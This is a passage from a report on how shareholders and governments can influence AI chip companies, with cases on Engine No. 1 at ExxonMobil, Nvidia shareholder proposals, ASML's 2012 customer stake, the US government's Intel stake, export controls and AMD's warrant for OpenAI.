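His suggestion of buying bitcoin has a similar problem. A higher bitcoin price encourages people to spend more on bitcoin mining, which competes with AI for electricity and sites. But several mining companies, including IREN and CleanSpark, have since turned to AI data centres. The power connections they built for bitcoin now help AI companies expand.

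Buying farmland where a data centre might go could delay a project, especially if there are few alternative sites. But the owner would have to turn down very large offers. A 100-megawatt data centre that earns $20,000 per chip each year brings in about $1.3 billion a year, so its developer can pay many times what the land is worth to a farmer. If the owner still refuses, the developer may be able to build on a neighbouring field and use the same grid connection.

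## Small shareholders and company votes: ExxonMobil and Nvidia

In May 2021, shareholders of the oil company ExxonMobil elected three directors whom its management had opposed. Engine No. 1, a new investment fund that owned about 0.02% of the company, had nominated them. Their election is the strongest example of a small shareholder influencing a giant company.

### How Engine No. 1 won

Engine No. 1 announced its campaign in December 2020, when the fund held about 917,000 ExxonMobil shares worth roughly $40 million. It argued that ExxonMobil had served its shareholders badly and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Over the previous ten years the shares had lost 20%, dividends included, while the S&P 500 had returned 277%. ExxonMobil had spent heavily on projects that earned little, and it lost $22 billion in 2020. The fund also complained that none of the independent directors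 had experience in the energy industry. Its four candidates for the board included the former head of a large refining company.

The fund's own votes made no difference to the result. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which run index funds, together held about a fifth of ExxonMobil. BlackRock voted for three of the four candidates, and Vanguard and State Street voted for two each. Public pension funds in California and New York also backed the campaign. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors how to vote, backed it too, although neither supported all four candidates.

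Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million on its campaign, and ExxonMobil expected to spend at least $35 million more than in a normal year. During the campaign, ExxonMobil's shares rose from a little over $40 to just under $60, mostly because oil prices recovered. The fund gained roughly $16 million on its holding, which more than covered its costs, but another campaigner couldn't count on a similar rise in the share price.

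### What ExxonMobil did next

The three new directors made up a quarter of the board. In January 2022 ExxonMobil said it aimed to bring net emissions from the operations it runs to zero by 2050. This target leaves out emissions from customers burning its fuel, which are most of the total. The company later planned to spend up to $30 billion on low-carbon projects by 2030, but in December 2025 it cut that to about $20 billion.

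ExxonMobil's oil and gas output rose from the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to about 4.7 million in 2025. Much of the increase came from its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale company, for about $60 billion. Buying another company's wells doesn't by itself add to the world's supply, so these figures overstate the growth's harm to the climate.

A more useful comparison is between ExxonMobil's actual output and what it would have produced without the campaign. Before the pandemic, it was aiming for about 5 million barrels a day by 2025, and it fell about 6% short. But it had already cut its spending plans in 2020, before the vote, because oil prices had collapsed. That leaves little of the shortfall to attribute to the new directors, and there is no good evidence that the campaign reduced output.

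Engine No. 1 won by promising better returns, so its directors had no mandate to produce less oil where producing more was profitable. A safety campaign that won votes at a chip company with the same promise might get a better-informed board, but it would have trouble persuading that board to turn away profitable customers.

### Whether it could happen at a chip company

Engine No. 1 had a financial argument, years of poor returns to point to, and large shareholders willing to listen. Each ExxonMobil share also carried one vote. The table compares ExxonMobil with three companies in the AI supply chain.

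| | ExxonMobil, 2021 | Nvidia | TSMC | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past returns | −20% in ten years | 1,055% in three years to January 2026 | More than tripled, October 2023 to end of 2025 | Less than doubled in the same period |
| Important holders | Three index fund managers, about 20% | BlackRock 7.4%, Vanguard 7.3%, Jensen Huang 3.6% | Taiwan's government, about 6% | Fund managers; no founder or government block |
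| Votes | One per share | One per share | One per share, with cumulative voting for directors | Equal per share, but a foundation can acquire half the votes |

Nvidia's rules would allow a similar campaign. According to NVIDIA's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), every director stands for election each year, and Huang, the founder and chief executive, has no special voting shares. A group of up to 20 shareholders who have owned 3% of the company for three years can add two candidates to Nvidia's own ballot. At the company's value in early December 2026, 3% costs $99 billion. Smaller shareholders can also nominate candidates, but they have to run and pay for their own campaign, as Engine No. 1 did. A stake matching Engine No. 1's 0.02% would cost about $660 million. Since 2022, both sides' candidates have had to appear on one voting card, which makes it easier for an index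 fund to pick one or two outsiders.

AI safety investors would struggle to persuade other Nvidia shareholders that the directors have failed them. Nvidia's three-year return was among the highest in the S&P 500, and the fall in its share price in autumn 2026 erased only part of that gain.

There is still a financial argument for some safety measures. When the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, Nvidia lowered the top revenue goal for its executives' bonuses from $190 billion to $160 billion. An investor could argue that chips that verify their own location would reduce smuggling and make further restrictions less likely. But Nvidia was under little pressure, because its revenue that year reached $215.9 billion, more than even the original goal.

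Large fund managers are also less willing to oppose management than they were in 2021. BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% three years later. Since 2025, under guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a large passive investor that threatens to vote against directors may face heavier disclosure rules. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Tonello, 2026) describes voting influence as more fragmented. Vanguard's main filing on Nvidia, for example, covers 1.78 billion shares but reports sole voting power over only 13% of them.

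TSMC has an unusual rule that helps minorities. Taiwanese law gives each share as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder can give all of them to one candidate. In an election for n seats, anyone with more than

1/(n + 1)

of the votes cast is certain of winning one. With TSMC's ten seats, that is just over 9%, which would cost more than $90 billion for each $1 trillion of the company's value. TSMC elects its board only every three years. The government's fund already has a representative on it, and the founder, Morris Chang, keeps only about half a per cent of the shares. An outside campaign would therefore need the support of foreign fund managers, who own most of the company, and might well have the government against it.

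At ASML, shareholders have less say over who runs the company. Under Dutch rules for large companies, a supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives and proposes its own new members. Shareholders can reject a proposed member, but only by a majority vote that represents at least a third of the share capital. If a hostile investor still gained influence, an independent foundation could exercise an option to buy enough preference shares to match the votes of all the ordinary shareholders combined. The foundation exists to protect the company's independence, so it would probably resist a takeover attempt by a safety-minded investor as firmly as one by anyone else.

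### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder who can't win board seats can still put a question to a vote. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, US companies generally have to include shareholders' proposals in the voting materials they send out before the annual meeting. To file a proposal, a shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year. At $136.81 a share, $2,000 is about 15 Nvidia shares.

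Most shareholder proposals are requests, because state law leaves the running of a company to its board. They usually ask directors to publish a report or adopt a policy, and the directors may refuse even if a majority votes in favour. Companies still take them seriously, because investors who feel ignored can vote against directors the following year. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reports that shareholder campaigns prompted FedEx to review its executive severance policy and helped persuade Netflix to elect directors every year.

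The rule lets companies leave out some proposals, including those about ordinary business, such as which customers to supply. A request that Nvidia stop selling to a particular lab would probably count as ordinary business, while a request for a report on how the board oversees dangerous uses of its chips would have a better chance of reaching a vote. In February 2025 the SEC's staff made exclusion easier by asking whether an issue is significant to the company instead of to society, as they had before.

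A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff for a letter agreeing not to object. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their view on most requests, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown, as EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) explains. Companies now mostly have to decide for themselves whether they can exclude a proposal, and a shareholder who disagrees may have to sue. EIN Presswire's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) finds that many companies still let proposals go to a vote, especially ones unlikely to get much support, and that there were no mass exclusions.

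Rule 14a-8 may not last. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026), published on 1 December 2026, gives talking points for people visiting members of Congress to oppose the SEC's rescission of the rule. Without it, Nvidia's bylaws would still let shareholders raise business at its meeting, but they would have to reach the other shareholders at their own expense instead of through Nvidia's materials. Small shareholders would lose their cheapest form of influence.

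### Proposals about AI

Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, a survey by the proxy adviser ISS, counts proposals that mention AI as well as others filed at companies for which AI is a core business. Most concerned social issues, including child safety, misinformation, privacy, the use of people's data and the effects of AI on workers. Others asked about board oversight, energy and water use, weapons development, or customers' use of a company's technology for surveillance. Average support fell during the period, though less sharply than support for social and environmental proposals in general. Some proposals received high support. In 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix went to proposals for a report on how the company uses AI.

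In 2025 the number of AI proposals on ballots held steady while other social and environmental proposals became much rarer. The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) counts 18 AI-related proposals in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 4* (2026) reviewed 11 in 2026, ten of them at US companies. Their average support was 8.9%, and the highest was 18.4%, for a proposal asking Amazon how it would keep its climate commitments while building data centres for AI.

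Shareholders rejected most proposals of any kind that year. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, records that 13 of 164 governance proposals and none of 110 social proposals passed. An AI safety proposal would probably count as social.

Low support also makes a proposal harder to resubmit. A company can exclude a repeat proposal that last got less than 5% if it has been voted on once in the past five years, less than 15% if twice, or less than 25% if three times. A proposal that gets the 2026 average of 8.9% on its first vote can return, but if it then gets less than 15%, the company can keep it off the ballot for about three years.

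Kelly Poole of As You Sow, a non-profit that filed several of the 2026 proposals on energy, told Raimonde that the point of filing is more to signal concern and inform other investors than to win the vote. But Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group with similar methods, closed in May 2026 after concluding that pressure from investors "only works at the margins".

### Nvidia's proposals

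Nvidia's shareholders have given far more support to proposals about their own rights than to proposals about the effects of its products. The table uses Nvidia's notice and the texts collected by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mainly religious investors.

| Year | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hold a shareholder vote before making it harder to nominate directors | Withdrawn after an agreement |
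| 2024 | Let holders of 15% of the shares call a special meeting | Nvidia introduced the right in 2024 |
| 2026 | Replace supermajority rules with simple majorities | Passed with 87% |
| 2026 | Report emissions from customers' use of its chips | Rejected, with 18% in favour |
| 2026 | Report on religious discrimination and staff groups | Rejected |
| 2026 | Report on bias in hiring and training | Rejected |
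| 2026 | Explain the reasons for military sales | Filed, but not on the ballot |
| 2026 | Disclose payments for lobbying | Filed, but not on the ballot |

Myra Young, who filed the 2023 proposal, seems to have got part of what she asked for. She wanted a binding promise that shareholders would vote on any new disclosure demands for people who nominate directors. Nvidia's 2026 notice promises that the board will consult shareholders "of various holdings size" before it makes such demands. The right to call special meetings also came with a condition, since the shareholders must have held their 15% for a year. A later proposal, in PRI's *Special shareholder meeting at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, calls the rules limited "to the point of uselessness". (PRI is a network of investors that keeps a database of proposals.)

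Nvidia's vote on simple majorities shows that a non-binding proposal can win by a wide margin and still fall short of the support a binding change would need. John Chevedden, a private investor who files many such proposals, asked Nvidia to drop the rules that require more than a simple majority for some decisions. The board had itself proposed this in 2025, but according to Chevedden it won the support of only 65% of all shares, and the charter required 67%. In 2026 the board opposed his request, calling repeated proposals on the topic a poor use of time. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board* (2026) gives the count as 14.6 billion votes for and 2.2 billion against. That is 87% of the votes cast for or against but only 60% of all shares, because many shareholders didn't vote. With the same turnout, a binding change would have needed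 more than 96% of the votes cast for or against.

Green Century, an investment firm with an environmental mission, filed the emissions proposal. Its fund held more than $5 million of Nvidia shares, according to its *Shareholder Proposal No. 7 on NVIDIA Corporation’s 2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The firm pointed out that AMD and Intel already publish estimates of these emissions. The proposal won 18% of the vote, or about 3 billion shares, more than three times Huang's holding. Assuming BlackRock and Vanguard both voted against it, support would have reached only about 39% if they had instead backed it with all the shares shown for them in NVIDIA's list of large holders.

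Talks outside the annual meeting may have done more. Green Century's *Shareholders call for NVIDIA to report carbon costs of AI* (2026) says the firm secured a commitment from Nvidia in 2023 to set a renewable energy goal. Nvidia later reported matching all the electricity used at sites it controlled with renewable energy in the year to January 2025. Green Century is describing its own success, and Nvidia might have set a goal without being asked, since other large technology companies did so too. The commitment also cost Nvidia very little compared with its profits.

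None of these proposals concerns catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of an AI system or using one to make biological weapons. The one on military sales comes closest. In its full text, available in PRI's *Rationale for Engaging in Military Sales at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, the proposer asks how such sales benefit shareholders despite lower margins and the risk of lawsuits, but not what the chips might do. Mishra doesn't list catastrophic risk among the subjects for US companies between 2022 and 2025 either, and there is no known proposal about it at another chip company.

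A safety-minded investor could easily file the first such proposal. The deadline for Nvidia's 2027 meeting is 12 January 2027. The proposal might ask the board to report on whether hardware-enabled mechanisms could help detect smuggled chips or large unreported training runs. Judging by the votes so far, it would lose heavily, but Nvidia would have to give its reasons for opposing it, and the filer could offer to withdraw it in return for a meeting or a modest commitment. The filer needs only a few thousand dollars of shares, held for long enough, and a good argument, so wanting to file proposals is no reason to put millions into Nvidia.

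### Do shareholders want safer technology than executives do?

*Technology governance shareholder activism* argues that shareholders of technology companies should prefer technologies that harm society less than the ones executives prefer. If so, safety campaigners would have allies among shareholders.

People usually expect this because large investors own a bit of everything. Suppose a fund has 5% of its money in Nvidia and 95% in other companies, and a safety measure would cut Nvidia's value by 10%. The fund would lose 0.5% of its wealth on Nvidia, but it would break even if the measure prevented enough damage elsewhere to raise the value of its other holdings by 0.53%. Huang, whose fortune is nearly all in Nvidia, would lose close to 10%.

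The study looked at annual meeting documents from the fifty largest technology companies for proposals to steer technology towards less social risk. The number of such proposals grew quickly from 2015, and by 2024 they made up a fifth of all proposals. Shareholders of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised concerns about AI and cloud computing, and in some cases the company changed its behaviour. The study describes this as part of a wider social movement that turned to companies because it had little hope of new laws.

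Shareholder proposals are good evidence that some shareholders disagree with executives, but little evidence of what the rest think. One person with $2,000 of shares can file a proposal, and many filers are religious investors or non-profits with aims beyond profit. Votes are a better guide to what most shareholders want, and in 2026 the average AI proposal lost by about ten to one.

The Oxford Internet Institute's research project *Shareholder AI activism* attributes the defeat of earlier initiatives to the unusual governance of technology companies. That explanation fits Meta and Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes, but not Nvidia, where every share has one vote and 82% of the votes cast still went against the emissions report.

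The argument from broad ownership is also incomplete for AI. A fund that owns the whole market owns Microsoft, Amazon and the other companies that buy Nvidia's chips, and a measure that made chips scarcer or more expensive could hurt them as well. The fund has a financial reason to support such a measure only if it expects the harm from AI to lower share prices soon enough to outweigh these losses. A small chance of a catastrophe in ten years may matter enormously to the people whose savings the fund manages but hardly affect its decisions this year.

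### What large shareholders ask for

Several large investors have published what they expect of companies on AI. Mishra reports that in February 2024 the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition on ethical AI included investors managing more than $8.5 trillion. Many of them refer to existing standards, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Oxford project names the Church of England among the shareholders that have pressed technology companies for more responsible policies.

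Norway's sovereign fund is the most important example because of its size: it is worth about $2 trillion and owns a little over 1% of Nvidia. In August 2023 its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, published a paper on responsible AI that asks boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, be open about how the systems work, and manage the risks to people and society. The fund backed the 2024 proposal at Apple. In the same year it voted against ExxonMobil's lead independent director, who kept his seat, after the company sued two small shareholders over a climate proposal.

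At Nvidia's value in early December 2026, the Norwegian fund's stake was worth about $40 billion, or 400 times as much as a $100 million holding. A safety-minded investor who persuaded the fund to support a proposal would add far more votes than they could buy. They would have to make a case that fits the fund's duty to earn returns for Norwegians. They would also have to ask for something more specific than the fund did in its 2023 paper, because a chip company can meet most of those requests with a board committee and a published policy while still selling the same chips to the same customers.

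## Large stakes without control: ASML's customers in 2012 and the US government at Intel

Norway's fund owns a little over 1% of Nvidia, but other buyers have taken much larger stakes in chip suppliers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. In 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel. In both cases the buyers agreed to give up most of their votes, so they had less influence than stakes that large would normally bring.

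### What ASML's customers bought

In 2012 ASML was developing two expensive technologies: extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and equipment for larger silicon wafers, the discs that factories cut into chips. The new wafers would be 450 mm across instead of the usual 300 mm. That gives them 2.25 times the area, so a factory could cut about twice as many chips from each one.

In 2012, ASML invited its largest customers to buy shares and help pay for its research so that both technologies would arrive sooner (ASML, 2012). Intel hoped to get the machines up to two years earlier (Telecompaper, *Intel buys stake in ASML, invests in wafer technology*, 2012). Intel signed in July, and TSMC and Samsung followed in August. All three paid €39.91 a share and promised to fund research over five years.

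| Buyer | Stake in ASML | Price of the shares | Research payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.51 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

ASML paid the whole €3.85 billion from the share sale to its other shareholders and merged every 100 of their shares into 77, as it announced that November. The 23 shares removed from each 100 were worth about €918, at €39.91 each. The result was much the same as if the existing shareholders had sold 23% of the company directly to the customers. Although the customers had bought newly issued shares, which normally count as primary capital, the only new money ASML could spend was the €1.38 billion for research. That averaged €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML spent on research and development in 2012.

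The shares came with very few votes. A Dutch foundation held each customer's shares and gave the customer certificates in return. According to ASML's filed description of its agreement with Intel, Intel could vote only on certain decisions, including a merger that would transform ASML, the sale of most of its business, and an issue of new shares equal to at least a quarter of its capital. Intel would also get its votes back if an outsider tried to acquire 20% or more of ASML. The list of decisions doesn't include choosing supervisory board members, so Intel could not vote on them with its 63 million shares, though any ordinary shareholder could.

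Intel also promised not to own more than 19.9% of ASML for six years and to keep its shares for at least two and a half. ASML said it wanted the limits to protect its "strategic and operational independence".

### What the research contracts achieved

Intel had more say over the machines through the other contracts it signed on the same day. It promised €553 million for research on 450 mm equipment and €276 million for research on EUV, and it committed to buy a set number of both kinds of machine. ASML gave Intel discounts in return and agreed to pay credits if it missed certain dates. It also agreed, on some conditions, to install enough capacity to meet Intel's forecast needs for 450 mm equipment until 2022. These terms gave ASML a reason to hurry, but ASML kept "sole control" over development and owned all the resulting patents.

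Intel soon found that it had little control. In December 2013, less than a year and a half after the deal, SemiAccurate's *ASML stops 450mm dead* (2013) reported that ASML had halted the 450 mm project. A spokesperson told Silicon Semiconductor that ASML had paused the work until customers' demand was clear, and chipmakers never adopted the larger wafers. Intel had promised two thirds of its research money to this project and owned 15% of ASML, yet its contract left the decision to ASML. The money wasn't necessarily wasted, since ASML said that much of the work was also useful for EUV machines, and the contract allowed the two companies to agree on a replacement project. Customers did influence the decision to stop, but as buyers who weren't ready to order the machines rather than as shareholders.

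EUV lithography succeeded. According to ASML's annual report for 2019, customers began making chips in high volume on EUV machines that year, after 20 years of work. This just met the target ASML had set in 2012, which was the second half of the decade. Samsung and TSMC were the first to do so. Intel had bought the largest stake in ASML and paid the most for research, but it did not start high-volume production with EUV until 2023. Although the delay was mostly Intel's own doing, its stake gave it no way to keep the machines from its rivals in the meantime.

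It is hard to tell how much time the research money saved, because in 2013 ASML also took over the maker of its light sources. Weak light sources had been one of the main causes of delay. ASML's *Statutory Annual Report 2013* says the main purpose of both the takeover and the customers' investment was to speed up the next generation of lithography. The money probably helped, given how much it added to ASML's research budget, but nobody has shown that it saved the two years Intel hoped for.

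Everyone involved in the deal wanted better chips sooner, and safety was not among its aims. ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, promised that the results would be available "to every semiconductor manufacturer with no restrictions". Foundries now use EUV machines to make the most advanced AI chips. If the customers' money changed anything about AI, it made powerful chips available earlier. The case can't show whether shareholders could make a chip supplier turn away dangerous customers, because these shareholders never tried.

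The shares were a very good investment, and the customers' gains did not depend on having any influence over ASML. TSMC sold its whole stake in 2015, soon after it was free to do so. In 2016 Samsung sold half of its shares for about €606 million, more than it had paid for all of them, and it sold the rest in 2023. Intel had sold most of its stake by the end of 2018.

### How the US government got its stake in Intel

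By 2025 Intel had fallen behind TSMC in manufacturing and Nvidia in AI chips, and it needed money for new factories. The Biden administration had awarded it up to $7.865 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States. Intel had received $2.2 billion of this when the Trump administration held back the rest.

On 7 August 2025 Donald Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. They met four days later. On a call on 18 August, David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, proposed that Intel give the government shares in return for the grants. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of the call, which have come out in a shareholder's lawsuit. Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could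 refuse, but said he couldn't predict the consequences. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The directors thought the terms unattractive, according to the board's minutes, but approved a deal on 22 August.

The government therefore had its greatest influence over Intel before it owned any shares. That influence came from withholding money the company needed and from the other things a president can do to a business.

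Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms. The government released $8.87 billion it had already awarded to Intel. About $5.7 billion of this was the rest of the factory grants, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US military. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47, when the market price was nearly $25.

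At closing, the government received 274.6 million of these shares. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. Intel had released about 24 million of them by 26 September 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). Intel has diluted the stake by issuing shares to others, including 210.5 million that it agreed to sell in August 2026. The government now holds just under 6% of the company, or about 8% counting the shares still in escrow.

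### What the government can and cannot do with its shares

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, according to Intel. It must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, and against anything the board opposes. It can vote freely only in a few cases, such as when a proposal would damage Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement.

These terms protect Intel's directors from other shareholders. Holders of about 3.97 billion shares took part in the company's annual meeting in May 2026, according to Intel (2026). If the government voted 275 million of those shares with the board, a proposal that the board opposed would have needed nearly 54% of the remaining votes to pass. The government, one of Intel's largest shareholders, has promised to vote against any safety campaigner's proposal that the board opposes.

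The government also gave up influence it already had. Under the original grant contract, Intel had to reach milestones in building and production before it received each payment. It also had to share some of the cash from any project that did much better than expected. Intel reported that the deal removed both requirements, along with most others. Intel still can't spend the grants on dividends or buybacks, and still faces limits on expanding chip production in certain countries. So the government exchanged rules about what Intel built for shares it can't vote as it likes, which is a poor trade for anyone who wants influence.

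The US government's Intel stake has been a very good trade for financial exposure. Intel's shares closed at $62.54 on 1 December 2026, about three times the deal price. All 433.3 million of the government's shares, including those still in escrow, were then worth $27.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). They had been worth $61.7 billion at the June peak of $142.35 a share. AI demand probably explains much of the gain since 2025. Intel (2026) reported second-quarter revenue 25% higher than a year earlier, although it was still making a loss.

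One part of the deal does restrain Intel. The government has a five-year warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. It covers 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but the government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business. If that happened with the shares at $62.54, the government would gain

240.5 million × ($62.54 − $20) = $10.2 billion

at the expense of the other shareholders. At the June peak, the gain would have been $29.4 billion. Intel's directors can still sell the foundry, but they would need an offer good enough to make up for this loss. The restraint would weaken if the share price fell towards $20. It doesn't depend on how many shares the government already owns, and Intel could have given the same warrant to an investor with none.

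The courts may still undo the deal. Richard Paisner, the Intel shareholder who brought the lawsuit in March 2026, argues that the board gave in to extortion and that the Commerce Department had no authority to demand shares. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and got the grants released immediately. The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act gives it discretion over the terms of funding agreements. The court set a hearing for 10 December 2026.

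### Stakes in mining and chip equipment

Intel is the best-known case, but the Los Angeles Times says the Trump administration has taken stakes in dozens of public companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, an American producer of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Together with warrants, the shares gave the department a claim on about 15% of the company. Later that year the government took 5% of Lithium Americas and agreed to take 10% of Trilogy Metals. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines.

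Besides buying shares in MP Materials, the Defense Department guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, when the market price was little more than half that. It also guaranteed buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory. Without these guarantees, Chinese producers could have made the factory unprofitable by cutting their prices. An investor with $400 million could have bought a similar number of shares, but few investors could have offered the same guarantees.

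### What governments do without owning shares

The Dutch government can decide which countries buy ASML's machines without owning a stake in the company. Under pressure from the United States, it has refused since 2019 to license exports of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. The three customers who together owned 23% of ASML had no such power, and the company had promised them only that the technology would be open to everyone.

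The United States uses export licences in the same way for AI chips. Nvidia has repeatedly had to change what it sells in China and has sometimes had to stop selling there.

| Date | US measure | What happened to Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for the A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia sold slower versions, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Licence required for the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
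| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
| August 2025 | H20 exports allowed in return for 15% of revenue | Sales were only about $50 million in the next quarter |
| December 2025 | H200 exports allowed in return for 25% of revenue | Nvidia had earned nothing from them by late February 2026 |

Export controls have changed where chips go. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in making the controls sound costly, but the company's accounts show a similar collapse in H20 sales. But smugglers have brought many restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad.

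American licences don't explain all of the change, because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale. In February 2026 it was still unclear whether China would allow imports of the H200. Both governments were then deciding whether the chips could be sold, and neither was acting as a shareholder.

Under the current US policy, which dates from January 2026, the Commerce Department considers applications to export H200 chips to China case by case. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave for China, and a seller can't ship more than half as many there as it ships to American customers. The rule doesn't cover the newer and faster Blackwell chips. A safety-minded shareholder would want to set conditions like these on who can buy which chips, and how many.

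Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* describes the payments of 15% and 25% as deals between Nvidia and the president. The payments would bring in more from Nvidia's sales to China than a large shareholding would. If Nvidia makes 55 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, a 10% shareholder has a claim on $55 million of the profit from $1 billion of sales to China. A 15% charge on the same sales raises $150 million, and a 25% charge raises $250 million.

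But such payments give the government a reason to approve more exports, even when its security officials prefer fewer. The government then has the same conflict of interest as the AI policy analyst who owns chip shares. The payments may also be unlawful. Paisner has sued Nvidia's directors over them in a separate case, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed it would follow federal regulations and made no illegal agreement.

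Rules on verifying where chips are would help enforce the export controls, but so far they are only proposals. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location before export. Sellers would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that chips had been diverted to another place or user. Such a law would apply to every American seller, whereas if shareholders persuaded one company to add the feature voluntarily, buyers who wanted to hide their chips could go to a competitor.

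The government has also influenced who runs Nvidia, where it has no stake like the one in Intel. Huang lost his job as chief executive in November 2026. On 17 November the chair of the board said there were no plans to bring him back, but six days later Nvidia announced his return. The company said that input from senior US officials had convinced the directors that his return posed no risk to national security, Kasanmascheff reports. Trump said he had persuaded the board himself, though he likes to take credit for such things, and shareholders may have wanted Huang back too. Still, officials told the directors that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation, an assurance that no investor could have given.

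### The case for large stakes

One argument that large stakes do bring influence is that ASML's customers might never have paid for the research without the shares. Under its contracts, Intel did not have to fund the 450 mm project until it had received its first block of shares, or the EUV project until it had received the second.

The research would help a customer's competitors as much as the customer itself, so each had an incentive to let the others pay. Owning part of ASML let the customers recover some of the cost from its profits. Intel paid €2.51 billion for its shares and promised €829 million for research, so a 33% rise in the share price would cover the research. ASML's 2019 report credits its investors, including three of its biggest customers, with making EUV possible.

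This account convincingly explains why the deal included shares. It suggests that a safety-minded investor might get a company to do something useful by combining an investment with a contract. But in this account the shares are a form of payment, and the customers would have had the same incentive if their shares had carried no votes.

The voting limits are better evidence for the power of a large stake. ASML would hardly have insisted on them if it had thought a shareholder with 15% was harmless. If owners of 70% of the shares vote at a meeting, a block of 23% makes up about a third of the votes cast. Three customers who voted together might have been able to block a new member of the supervisory board, or at least win concessions by threatening to. So a large stake with ordinary votes could bring real influence, but it is hard to get. A company that issues a large block of shares can insist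 on voting limits, as ASML and Intel both did. An investor who buys on the stock exchange avoids such limits, but a tenth of Intel would have cost about $33 billion at the price on 1 December 2026.

The US government may also have more influence at Intel than its contract gives it. Directors might hesitate to offend a shareholder that also sets tariffs, buys military chips and grants export licences. Intel warned investors that the stake, together with the government's power over laws and regulations, could limit the company's future deals. A private investor with the same shares and contract would have none of those powers, so the directors would have much less reason to care what it thought.

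Most safety-minded investors can copy only the contracts. The warrant at Intel is a useful model because it makes one decision expensive without requiring any votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor puts $50 million into a chip start-up worth $1 billion and also gets a warrant for another 5% of the company at today's price, usable only if the start-up sells chips that can't confirm their location. If the company grows to $5 billion, selling such chips would give the investor about $200 million at the other owners' expense. The founders would agree to this only if they needed the money badly or already intended to keep location checks in their chips.

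## Shares exchanged for chip supply: Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic

Intel gave the US government a warrant to discourage a sale of its foundry business. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, uses warrants to win customers. In October 2025 it promised OpenAI up to 160 million of its shares if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips. Nvidia, Amazon and Google have mostly bought shares in companies that use their chips instead. These deals bring more influence than ordinary shareholdings because they also include chips, data centres or credit that a lab needs.

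### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

Under the terms in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI can buy the 160 million shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million in total, until 5 October 2030. It earns the shares in blocks as it buys chips, measured by the power they draw. OpenAI earns the first block after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the last only when it has bought six gigawatts. Chips that other companies buy on OpenAI's behalf can count too. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last block. AMD removed further technical and commercial conditions, along with the detailed schedule, from the public copy.

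OpenAI firmly committed to buying only the first gigawatt. If it meets every condition, its share of the company will depend on how many other shares exist. AMD (2026) had about 1,630.6 million in April 2026, so OpenAI would own

160 / (1,630.6 + 160) = 8.9%

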